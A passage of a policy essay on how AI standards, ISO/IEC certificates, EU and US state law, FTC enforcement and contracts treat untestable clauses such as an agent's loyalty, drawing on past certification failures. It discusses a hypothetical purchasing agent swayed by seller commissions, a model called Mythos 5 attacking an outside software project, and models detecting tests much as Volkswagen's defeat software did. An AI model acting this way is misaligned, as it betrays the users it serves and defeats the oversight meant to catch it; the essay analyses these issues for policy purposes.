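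Under voluntary guidance, the companies with the most to disclose have the least reason to do so. Suppose one provider publishes the useful entry about commissions and its competitor publishes nothing. A buyer comparing the two will see a problem with the first agent and none with the second, though the second may be worse. NIST concedes in *Framing Risk* that using the framework alone will not provide "the appropriate incentives". Buyers or regulators have to provide them, and according to Pillsbury, regulators often base their expectations on NIST's guidance.

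A standards committee could supply part of the missing obligation by writing that the provider *shall* publish an entry for each property on a fixed list. Each entry would give the test used and the result, or the words "not measured" and the reason. Even when the property itself cannot be verified, an auditor can check whether the entry exists and whether the provider's test records contradict it. If the committee put the influence of commissions on the list, a provider could no longer omit the subject because it had not thought of it.

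## How certificates, laws and contracts give untested clauses force

A standard has little force until somebody relies on it. A certifier can issue a certificate against it, a legislature can reward companies that follow it, and a buyer can cite it in a contract. They usually did not write the standard, so they may not know which of its clauses have a test.

Suppose the maker of the purchasing agent copies the committee's clause into its published AI policy: "Our agent acts in its principal's interest." The company has tested whether the agent finds suitable machines and pays for them correctly, but not whether commissions influence the agent's choices.

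### Who may certify a company's AI management

The company might first seek a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the rules for certifiers. It adds to a general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation board, reproduces the requirements of both standards.

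Many of the rules protect the certifier's independence. The certifier may not carry out its clients' internal audits or advise them on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. The people who do the certification audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection, one year of experience with AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. An audit team's leader must normally have taken part in three supervised ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period, information security audits can count instead.

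An auditor with this background can judge whether the company followed its test plan. She may also notice if the plan is poor, because the audit team as a whole must know about machine learning and bias. But the evidence-gathering methods NABCB lists are interviews, observation of the company's processes, and review of documents and records. The list is not exhaustive, so she could ask to run the agent herself, but she is not required to.

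### What the auditor sees and what the buyer sees

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier studies the company's documents and the design of its management system. In stage 2, it checks whether the system works in practice and confirms that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

The promise of loyalty is now one of those policies, so a good auditor would ask how the company knows that it keeps the promise. The company might show her a target of fewer than one complaint per 1,000 purchases, and records showing that it met the target. She could object that users rarely notice commission bias. She must tie any finding of nonconformity to a specific requirement, and she could cite the ISO/IEC 42001 requirement that measurement methods produce valid results. An alert auditor with enough time could therefore discover that the test is missing.

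If the auditor does not object, the buyer is unlikely to find out. The client proposes the scope of the certificate, and the certifier must ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The detail is in the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen. The certificate must identify the version of this statement but need not reproduce it. Anyone can ask the certifier for the scope and status of a certificate, but the audit report is confidential unless the client publishes it. Even a doubt that the auditor wrote down may therefore never reach the people who use the agent.

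ISO/IEC try to prevent people from mistaking the certificate for a product certification. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and the client may not imply that the certifier has certified a product. If the client does so anyway, the certifier must act, for example by demanding a correction or withdrawing the certificate.

### From the certificate to the announcement

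AI companies have described their certificates with varying care. In January 2025, Anthropic announced certification "for our AI management system" and named the certifier, Schellman, and the body that had accredited Schellman (Anthropic, 2025). That part is exact, but the announcement then lists key elements of the framework, including "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended".

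That phrase refers to Anthropic's own testing. Nothing in the announcement indicates that Schellman tested any model's behavior, but a hurried reader could easily think it did, because the list comes right after a reference to "independent validation". It is harder to misread a page on Anthropic's support site, which lists the certificate simply as "AI Management Systems".

Anthropic's announcement also came six months before ISO/IEC 42006, so the company's first audit took place before there were special rules for AI auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public entry created or renewed that October, describes the purpose of the standard at some length but does not specify which of Anthropic's activities the certificate covers.

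Such a certificate concerns how the company manages its work, so Mythos 5's attack on an outside software project in July 2026 would not contradict it. A customer who had read the certificate as a statement about the models could reasonably feel misled, but the mistake would be mostly their own.

Other companies claim more. Salesforce writes that it "has achieved ISO 42001 accreditation for Agentforce", its AI agent product. The correct word is "certification", because accreditation bodies accredit the certifiers, who then certify companies. Salesforce may only mean that its work on Agentforce falls within the certificate's scope, but many readers will conclude that somebody approved the agents. Anaplan, which sells planning software, contrasts vendors who merely say that they are transparent and accountable with an audited system that "actually proves those commitments". An audit can prove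 the weaker claim that a company has a procedure for keeping its commitments.

The maker of the purchasing agent could truthfully put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website next to "Our agent acts in its principal's interest", a line quoted accurately from its policy. Together, the two statements would suggest that an independent body had checked the agent's loyalty.

### Certifying the agent itself

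ISO and IEC are also preparing ISO/IEC 42007, a guide for owners of schemes that certify AI systems rather than the companies behind them. ANSI's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) described the lack of international guidance on such schemes as a gap. The scheme owners could be regulators, industry associations or consumer groups.

A public early draft of ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (June 2024) lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy to verifiability. The list includes "trustworthiness" and "truthfulness" but not loyalty or alignment. A scheme owner would choose a few properties, state them as specified requirements, and set out how to assess them, including any test methods and sampling.

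The drafters say in a note that each property on the final list must eventually have a description that is "measurable and assessable". They expect to leave out any property that nobody can state as specified requirements, because conformity assessment would be impossible. This is close to the verifiability rule for ISO standards.

The draft also has an annex with a table for the 25 properties, with columns for a description, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards, but every cell was still empty. The empty assessment methods column has some use, because anyone who wanted to certify "trustworthiness" would see that they had to supply a method.

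The buyer might not be able to tell from a certificate how the system was tested. The drafters suggest that a certificate name the AI system, its intended uses, the requirements it fulfils and the period of validity. Their list omits the test method and the result, so a certificate for a loyalty scheme could look the same whether the laboratory ran 300,000 trials or interviewed the product manager. The drafters wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" about what should happen to a certificate when the provider updates the system.

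They also disagreed about management systems. Some favoured certifying the AI system and the company's management together. Others objected that a company sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so the result may fall short of what other people would accept. The maker that tolerated an average loss to its users of €5 per purchase is an example.

ISO/IEC 42007 has since become a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. According to DIN's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), the German public enquiry ran until 3 November. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, leads the project and expects publication in late 2027. Until then, scheme owners can launch certificates for AI agents without international guidance on what to put in them.

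### Presumption of conformity in European law

In the European Union, following a standard can have a direct legal benefit. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which nobody could test as written. Legislators can use such wording because they expect standards to supply the detail.

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, assesses the result, and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, the law presumes that a provider who conforms to the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (iTeh Standards, 2024), the European committee's technical report on the subject, describes the same mechanism. An authority can still challenge the provider, but it has to explain why conformity was not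 enough.

An untested clause would do unusual damage in a harmonised standard. If the standard merely repeated that accuracy "shall be appropriate", a provider could decide that 90 per cent was appropriate, declare conformity, and claim the presumption that it complies with the Act. The authority would then have to argue against a company that had, on paper, followed the official standard. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it could do all this without anyone outside the company checking the figure.

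The Commission's 2023 request therefore asked for objectively verifiable criteria and practical methods of checking them. In a 2024 brief, its Joint Research Centre added that the standards should be prescriptive and clear, cover AI systems and not only organisations, and address risks to people's health, safety and rights. A management system built around a company's own objectives does not meet that description. For third-party assessment of high-risk systems, the European committee likewise prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products.

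Somebody is most likely to notice a missing test in time when a clause gains force by this route, because the Commission can refuse to publish the reference. But the route is slow. The standards were originally due in April 2025. The first one to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so only in October 2025, and the standards bodies then aimed to finish the main ones by the end of 2026, although the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone those rules, largely because the standards were late, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

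The same European committee is adopting the rules for certifiers. CEN's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2026) shows that the public enquiry on a European edition of ISO/IEC 42006 ended on 10 October. A European edition would not by itself create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission would still have to publish its reference.

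None of this would give the committee's clause much force. Household shopping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act contains no general duty of loyalty to the user. Because the presumption covers only the Act's requirements, a loyalty clause would give the provider no legal advantage. The provider could still mention the clause in its advertising.

### When a state law rewards following NIST

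Some American states also treat companies more leniently if they follow a framework. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile (a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework) or another recognised framework.

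NIST did not write these documents for that purpose. The profile lists more than 200 suggested actions for companies to choose from and sets no pass mark. A court that has to decide whether a company substantially complied will have to set its own threshold. It could count the actions the company took, or ask whether the company took the ones that mattered for its product.

In such a case, both sides could use the company's entry for properties that nobody measured. A company that recorded "influence of commissions: not measured, no staff available" followed NIST's advice more faithfully than one that recorded nothing, and it could offer the entry as evidence of compliance. The state could offer the same entry as evidence that the company knew about the gap. If courts mainly accept such entries as evidence against companies, companies will stop writing them.

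The purchasing agent is unlikely to test this, because the Texas prohibitions are narrow and mostly concern intentional harm, such as unlawful discrimination. Colorado's 2024 act was broader and, as passed, offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect, so Texas is the clearer example of such a defence in operation.

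California takes another approach in its law on the most advanced models, also in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they incorporate national and international standards, but they do not have to conform to any particular standard. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, so an exaggerated explanation carries a legal risk.

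### The advertiser has to have evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask more directly about a missing test. Federal law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

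In 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order in 2025 barred it from claiming without evidence that the chatbot was as good as a human lawyer. The FTC did not need a conformance test for legal advice because it only had to ask what evidence the company had.

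The maker of the purchasing agent would struggle to answer the same question. "Our agent acts in its principal's interest" suggests that the agent does not favour sellers in return for money, and the company has no evidence for this. The FTC also considers what an advertisement implies as a whole, so it could object to the combination of a loyalty promise and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if each statement were literally true.

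The company would probably reply that the promise is puffery, a vague boast that no sensible buyer takes literally. This defence is stronger for "on your side" than for "never influenced by commissions", so it perversely makes vaguer promises safer. The FTC also pursues only a small share of doubtful claims, so many companies will never have to defend theirs.

### What the White House's auditors will audit

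Six companies are about to hire auditors under an AI safety commitment that has no published criteria. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with provisions for internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

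On 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for its controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

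The auditors can therefore start work a month before the standards for the controls have to exist. The simplest option is to audit the company against its own internal standards. The auditors would then do much what a certifier does in stage 2 of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and a company with modest standards would pass more easily. They could instead use ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework, but neither contains a test of what a model tends to do. They could also run their own evaluations, but would then face the difficulties that the UK AI Security Institute had with models that suspect they are being tested.

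One part of the commitment does concern behaviour. The companies will announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. This idea of alignment is much narrower than loyalty, and part of it can be checked. If a company lists the systems a model may reach, an auditor can compare the list with the network logs. Such a check might catch an event like Mythos 5's attack in July. But "unexpected" is vague without a list, and a company can reduce the number of unexpected events by listing more systems.

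The auditors' independence is also uncertain. If the companies control the audits, the results are still first-party assessments, even when outside firms do the work. Whether they deserve more weight will depend on who chooses the questions, who sees the report, and whether the company can dismiss an auditor who finds problems.

The accord could gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely tells the public it has met the commitments might be making a deceptive claim. The FTC's chairman is one of the leaders of the government's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so the agency will at least know what the companies promised. It would be easy to prove that a company had failed to hire an auditor, but hard to prove that an audit was inadequate.

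### The clause in a contract

A buyer does not have to wait for any of these institutions. The small hotel whose housekeeper orders washing machines could write the clause into its contract with the provider. What it could later prove depends heavily on the wording:

| Wording | What the hotel would have to prove |
|---|---|
| The agent conforms to standard X | That X contains a loyalty requirement, and that the agent failed it |
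| The agent acts in the hotel's interest | What the hotel's interest was, and that the agent acted against it |
| The provider takes no commission without the hotel's written consent | That a seller paid, and that the hotel had not consented |
| The agent buys a lower-ranked offer in at most 1 per cent of purchases | The rate, measured by a procedure that the contract describes |

The first wording looks the most professional, but it could be worthless, because the hotel would have no claim if the committee turned its clause into a recommendation.

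The second wording has no test, but a court would not normally refuse to hear the case for that reason. Judges regularly decide whether somebody made "reasonable efforts" or supplied goods of "satisfactory quality". They would ask what the parties meant, look at the purchases, and hear experts. Unlike a testing laboratory, they could also order the provider to hand over its logs, its commission agreements and internal messages about those agreements.

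Courts do not have to follow a standard's test method. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed stone that swelled under a new building and cracked it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the harmonised standard for such stone did not bind the Irish courts on how to establish a breach of the contract.

The burden of proof is also lighter than in certification, because a civil claimant generally has to show only that her version is more likely than not. In the earlier example of 100 purchases, the probability that the agent was swayed was 88 per cent. That might persuade a court if the assumptions survived cross-examination, but it would be a poor basis for certifying that the other 12 per cent of such agents were loyal.

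### How courts judge human agents

The law has dealt with disloyal agents for centuries without a conformance test. A person who agrees to act for someone else, such as a broker or trustee, usually owes that person fiduciary duties, the most important of which is loyalty. Courts judge breaches case by case, after they happen.

Under fiduciary law, a claimant often does not have to prove that a commission caused an agent's bad choice, which would require knowing what the agent would have done without it. An agent breaches the duty simply by taking an undisclosed commission. In *FHR European Ventures* (2014), a company negotiating the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of investors had also accepted €10 million from the seller without properly telling them. The UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the investors, who did not have to prove that they had overpaid by that amount.

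English courts apply this rule even to honest agents. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), two men acting for a trust used what they had learned to buy shares. They made money for the trust as well as for themselves, and still had to give up their own profit, less an allowance for their work.

The difference is large for the purchasing agent. Suppose it makes a million purchases and earns an undisclosed €26 on half of them, while a fifth of all purchases leave the user €25 worse off. Users who had to prove their losses could recover at most €5 million. If they could instead claim every undisclosed commission, the provider would owe €13 million, and nobody would have to establish which purchases the commissions had influenced. In effect, courts have adopted a ban on secret payments as a substitute requirement that is easy to verify.

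The substitute has the usual weakness that a provider can avoid it. If the provider discloses the commission and obtains the user's informed consent, the agent may still favour the sellers that pay. A user who lost €25 will not sue alone. Courts also act late, and a judgment about the 2026 version of an agent settles little about the 2027 version.

It is also uncertain whether a provider would owe such duties. A program cannot owe a legal duty, so the claim would have to be against the company that runs it. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for customers and took commission from the lenders were not fiduciaries, because they were plainly pursuing their own commercial interests and had never undertaken to put the customer first. One customer still won under a statute on unfair credit relationships, partly because the commission was so large.

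A provider of a shopping agent could make the same argument as the dealers, but this would be much harder if the provider had promised in writing that its agent acts in its principal's interest. That promise might create the duty even though no laboratory can test it, so the provider's lawyers would probably try to take it out of the contract.

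## Evidence on whether untested clauses help or mislead

If the provider's lawyers remove the promise of loyalty, users might lose some protection, or they might lose only a reason to trust the agent too much. Both views imply predictions that could prove false.

If an untested clause helps, someone should eventually write a test for it, companies that accept it should behave better than similar companies that don't, or people who suffer harm should be able to use it to get compensation. If years pass and none of these happens, the clause has not helped.

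If untested clauses mislead, users will rely on conforming products more than the products deserve. Suppose a certified purchasing agent is biased in 20 per cent of purchases, but users think the figure is 1 per cent and so stop comparing offers themselves. They will then accept some worse offers that they would have avoided without the certificate. The certificate would not mislead them if they ignored it, or if the agent were biased in only 1 per cent of purchases. To show that a clause misleads, a researcher therefore has to measure both how the product behaves and how much users trust it.

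AI agents are new, so the longest records come from websites, factories, cars and household devices. In most of these cases, the problem was a certificate that implied more than anyone had checked, rather than strictly an untested clause. The purchasing-agent committee could easily face the same problem.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites. Sites that met its rules and paid up to $7,999 a year could display its seal. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

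Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. He used data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed programs offered by the sites on virtual computers and looked for spyware.

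| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

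When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association between TRUSTe certification and failing SiteAdvisor's tests was weaker but still statistically significant. Part of the original association may exist because TRUSTe's customers ran more complicated sites, which can fail the tests in more ways.

Weak criteria explain much of this result. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. Testers who gave an email address to one certified site received 485 emails a week from many different senders, and the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. The site could have followed every rule and still behaved in a way few visitors would call trustworthy. TRUSTe also did little to enforce its rules. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

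TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Edelman's figures are consistent with this, because he compared sites with each other and not with their own earlier behaviour. A bad site could have improved to get the seal and still have been worse than average. The programme may therefore have changed some conduct while misleading visitors about which sites were safe.

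The evidence that visitors relied on the seal is less direct. Edelman cites research that found merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers, and notes that hundreds of firms kept renewing their certification.

The rival BBBOnLine seal had stricter entry conditions, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. If its 287 sites had been no better than others, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and the chance of finding three or fewer would have been roughly 7 per cent. This is weak evidence that stricter checks work. The stricter checks were also hard to sell, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants.

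### A certificate three weeks before a fire

SA8000 is a standard for working conditions owned by Social Accountability International. The Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi to SA8000 on 20 August 2012, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people. Many were trapped behind locked exits, according to *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012).

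Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* quotes vague phrases from the standard, such as "a safe and healthy workplace environment". But even without a precise definition of safety, it is clear that a fire exit should open, and an inspector can check whether it does by pushing the door.

The weak part here was the audit, which a subcontractor carried out for RINA. Clean Clothes Campaign quotes a worker who said fire extinguishers were installed only when auditors visited. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes the certificate as based on an audit of policies, procedures and documentation. An auditor who mainly reads documents and announces her visits can miss a danger that workers see every day.

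This case has better evidence of reliance than the privacy seals. The German retailer KiK was the factory's main customer. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK says that an independent firm audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings were left, and that KiK placed its orders in good faith. It also mentions the SA8000 certificate. KiK had an obvious reason to say this after the fire, but a buyer with several clean reports would plausibly stop looking for problems.

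The certificate also complicated redress. It was meant to protect workers, but the factory owners' lawyer used it in their defence. A Karachi court found in 2020 that the fire was arson, but the audit can still be faulted because workers need to be able to escape a fire however it starts.

One disaster cannot show whether certified factories are generally more dangerous than uncertified ones. That would require comparing many factories, as Edelman did with websites.

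### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to pass a conformance test with a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides and a defined laboratory procedure. The company sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving.

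Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Specifying a test this precisely lets two laboratories reach the same verdict, but it also made the test easy for the software to recognise.

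The first affected cars were from the 2009 model year, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not issue its notice until September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the authorities found the software after independent analysis of the cars. A week after the notice, the EPA announced it would add screening for such software to its checks.

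Volkswagen's software for detecting emissions tests is the closest precedent for evaluation awareness in AI models. Volkswagen installed it deliberately, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. Investigators might therefore find no guilty engineer and no suspicious code.

The Volkswagen case also supports including untested clauses. American law bans "defeat devices", meaning anything that bypasses or disables a required part of the emissions controls. No fixed test can establish that a car has no such device, since a manufacturer can always invent a new one. But once investigators found Volkswagen's software, the ban gave them legal grounds to act. The company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

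The committee could write a similar ban on agents that favour the user only when they detect a test. A laboratory could never fully verify compliance, so the ban would not fit the ISO/IEC drafting rules, but a legislature could adopt it. A well-documented difference between an agent's behaviour in trials and in real purchases would be strong evidence of a breach.

### When the test came a year after the standard

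ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected household devices such as cameras, smart speakers and baby monitors, is a more encouraging example. The standards body ETSI published it in June 2020, with requirements and recommendations covering areas such as passwords, software updates and secure communication. ETSI did not publish the matching test specification, TS 103 701, until August 2021.

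Some requirements were concrete from the start, such as the rule that passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user. A looser one requires devices to use "best practice cryptography". ETSI explains this as cryptography that suits the purpose and has no known feasible attack, but two testers could disagree about what suits a baby monitor.

Under TS 103 701, the manufacturer first states which provisions the device meets and describes how. The laboratory then checks whether the described design would satisfy each provision and whether the device works as described. For passwords, testers examine how the manufacturer generates them and whether an attacker could guess the pattern. For cryptography, they can compare the manufacturer's choices with published lists of accepted methods. Testers still need some judgement, but they know what to ask for and what to compare it with.

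So a standard can be written before a test for it exists and still lead to one. But in 2020 security engineers already knew how to examine passwords and encryption, and mainly had to agree on a procedure and write it down.

British law then made compulsory only a small part of what the standard covers. Since April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required manufacturers of most connected consumer products to avoid shared default passwords, publish a way to report security problems, and state how long they will provide security updates.

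All three are easy to check. An official can compare the passwords of two devices and look for the other information on a website. The government also had another reason for choosing them. In its 2018 code of practice, it had already identified passwords, vulnerability reports and updates as the areas where action would bring the largest short-term security benefits.

The duty on updates shows the benefit and the drawback of making the law easy to check. Users want a device that stays secure, but the law only requires the manufacturer to state a minimum period for updates, which can be short. Buyers can at least compare these periods, much as they could compare declared failure rates for purchasing agents. The law leaves out the looser requirement on cryptography, so a device could comply with the law and still send poorly encrypted video from a child's bedroom.

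### Promises that nobody can fully write down

Defenders of vague clauses can also draw on the economics of contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the observation that contracts between people usually have gaps, because nobody can foresee every situation, courts cannot verify every fact, and careful drafting is expensive. People sign contracts anyway because law and custom help fill the gaps.

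They illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A human worker with an equally narrow contract will walk around the vase. She understands that the contract implicitly forbids breaking things, and she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she does.

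Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument extends naturally to vague written duties, although their example concerns an unwritten one and they do not discuss technical standards. If an unwritten rule about vases can guide a worker, "acts in its principal's interest" could guide a provider by pointing to what people already expect of brokers and trustees. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose so that a judge with better information can complete it later.

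The worker avoids the vase because she can predict what other people will condemn and would suffer from their condemnation. Both conditions would have to hold for AI agents to avoid it for the same reasons.

The first holds much better today than it did in 2018, because language models know a great deal about what people consider wrong. But in the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 continued an attack that it could recognise as harmful, and usually held back when researchers explicitly told it not to attack. These results come from one model in one situation, but they suggest that an express, specific instruction to the agent may work better than a general duty it has to infer.

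The second condition is harder to satisfy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that penalties such as fines and exclusion seem difficult to transfer to AI. They propose building in a counterpart of guilt, so that the system counts a loss when it predicts that a community would judge its action wrong. Nobody has shown that today's training methods produce this reliably.

The clause might still guide the company that trains the agent, because the company can be fined. This depends on how likely it is to get caught. Suppose it earns €26 from each biased purchase, and only one in 1,000 of these purchases leads to a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed €26,000 per detected purchase to make the bias unprofitable. Detection is difficult because a user who receives a decent washing machine usually has no reason to suspect bias.

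The same literature contains a warning about substitute requirements. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs with several tasks, only some of which are measurable. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching overall.

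Suppose a provider has five engineers improving price searches and five looking for commission bias. If a certificate covers only price searches, managers have a reason to move engineers from the bias work to the search work. The new standard could then make the agent less loyal than before. This danger is greatest when the tasks compete for the same staff and money. A requirement to log commissions would probably help with both tasks.

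### Whether ISO 14001 reduced pollution

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, works much like ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors can certify that a company has a management system, but the standard sets no limit on how much the company may pollute. It has existed since 1996, so researchers have had decades to examine whether requiring a management system reduces pollution.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility broke air pollution rules. They estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

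The main difficulty is self-selection. Facilities choose whether to certify, so comparing certified and uncertified facilities can overstate the effect of certification if cleaner facilities tend to choose it, or understate the effect if troubled ones do. Potoski and Prakash therefore estimated how likely each facility was to certify, based on features such as its size, inspections and earlier violations, then adjusted the comparison for that likelihood.

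The correction matters a great deal. Without it, certified facilities averaged 11.4 per cent of the time out of compliance and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of only about four days a year. Even the direction of this difference is doubtful, because they give the average for all facilities as 11.4 per cent, which is impossible if the uncertified 96 per cent averaged 12.5 per cent. The numbers would fit if the two groups had been swapped.

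The benefit could still be real. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to certify, so they may have started with more problems than the rest. Potoski and Prakash also found better compliance among certified facilities when they used other statistical models. But the estimate of 25 days relies heavily on statistical modeling, and nobody observed it directly.

*Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of emissions by the same researchers, found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than others did. Emissions are closer than compliance to what the public cares about, because a facility can break procedural rules without releasing any extra pollution.

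King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, examined having a management system separately from having it certified. Facilities with a system tended to improve the following year, but the study found no significant further improvement after certification. It also found that poorer performers were more likely to certify, and that certified facilities did worse than others in their industry. King, Lenox and Terlaak caution that most certificates were too recent for the study to rule out a later benefit.

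A buyer could therefore infer from a certificate that a supplier probably had a working system and was trying to improve, but would, on average, have been wrong to infer that the factory was already clean.

Companies also differ in how seriously they apply the standard. Aravind and Christmann examined this in 2011 with data from 72 American facilities. Overall, certified facilities did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well performed better. This fits symbolic adoption, in which a company obtains the certificate but changes little in its daily work. With so few facilities, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate overall difference. Even with 36 facilities in each group, researchers would miss a difference of half a standard deviation nearly half the time.

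Later research has not settled the matter. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that used measured environmental results. Eight favoured certification, six found no significant effect, one had mixed results, and one found that certified Korean plants used energy less efficiently. This count is a poor guide because the studies differ greatly in quality. One favourable study found that 75 per cent of certified plants reduced their toxic emissions, but it had no uncertified plants for comparison.

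The new analysis in the same paper covers 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Companies that certified more of their operations used less energy relative to their output and got more of that energy from renewable sources. Certification did not appear to make their use of fossil fuels cleaner.

In *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016), Zobel considered what firms were doing before they certified more carefully than most researchers. He followed 66 Swedish firms with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years. He found no significant difference between the two groups' rates of improvement in any of six areas, although the sample was again small.

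A certificate can also help indirectly. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, certified firms seem to have changed their emissions very little. But regulators apparently used the certificates to decide which firms to inspect, and those inspections reduced overall emissions. This works only if somebody has the power and money to inspect the firms without certificates.

### What a study of AI certificates would need

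It is unclear whether anyone has measured how standards or certificates affect the behaviour of AI models or users' trust in those models. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so nobody can have followed companies certified under it for as long as Zobel followed the Swedish firms.

The American studies of ISO 14001 could also draw on public emissions data, because large facilities had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they were certified. There does not appear to be a similar public record of how often AI agents act against their users. Without one, researchers would have to produce the data themselves, as SiteAdvisor did for websites.

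User trust would be fairly easy to study. A provider could show its certificate to a random half of its new users and record how often each group checks the agent's choices before paying. If the users who saw the certificate checked less often, they relied on it. Researchers would then need the agent's failure rate to decide whether that trust was justified.

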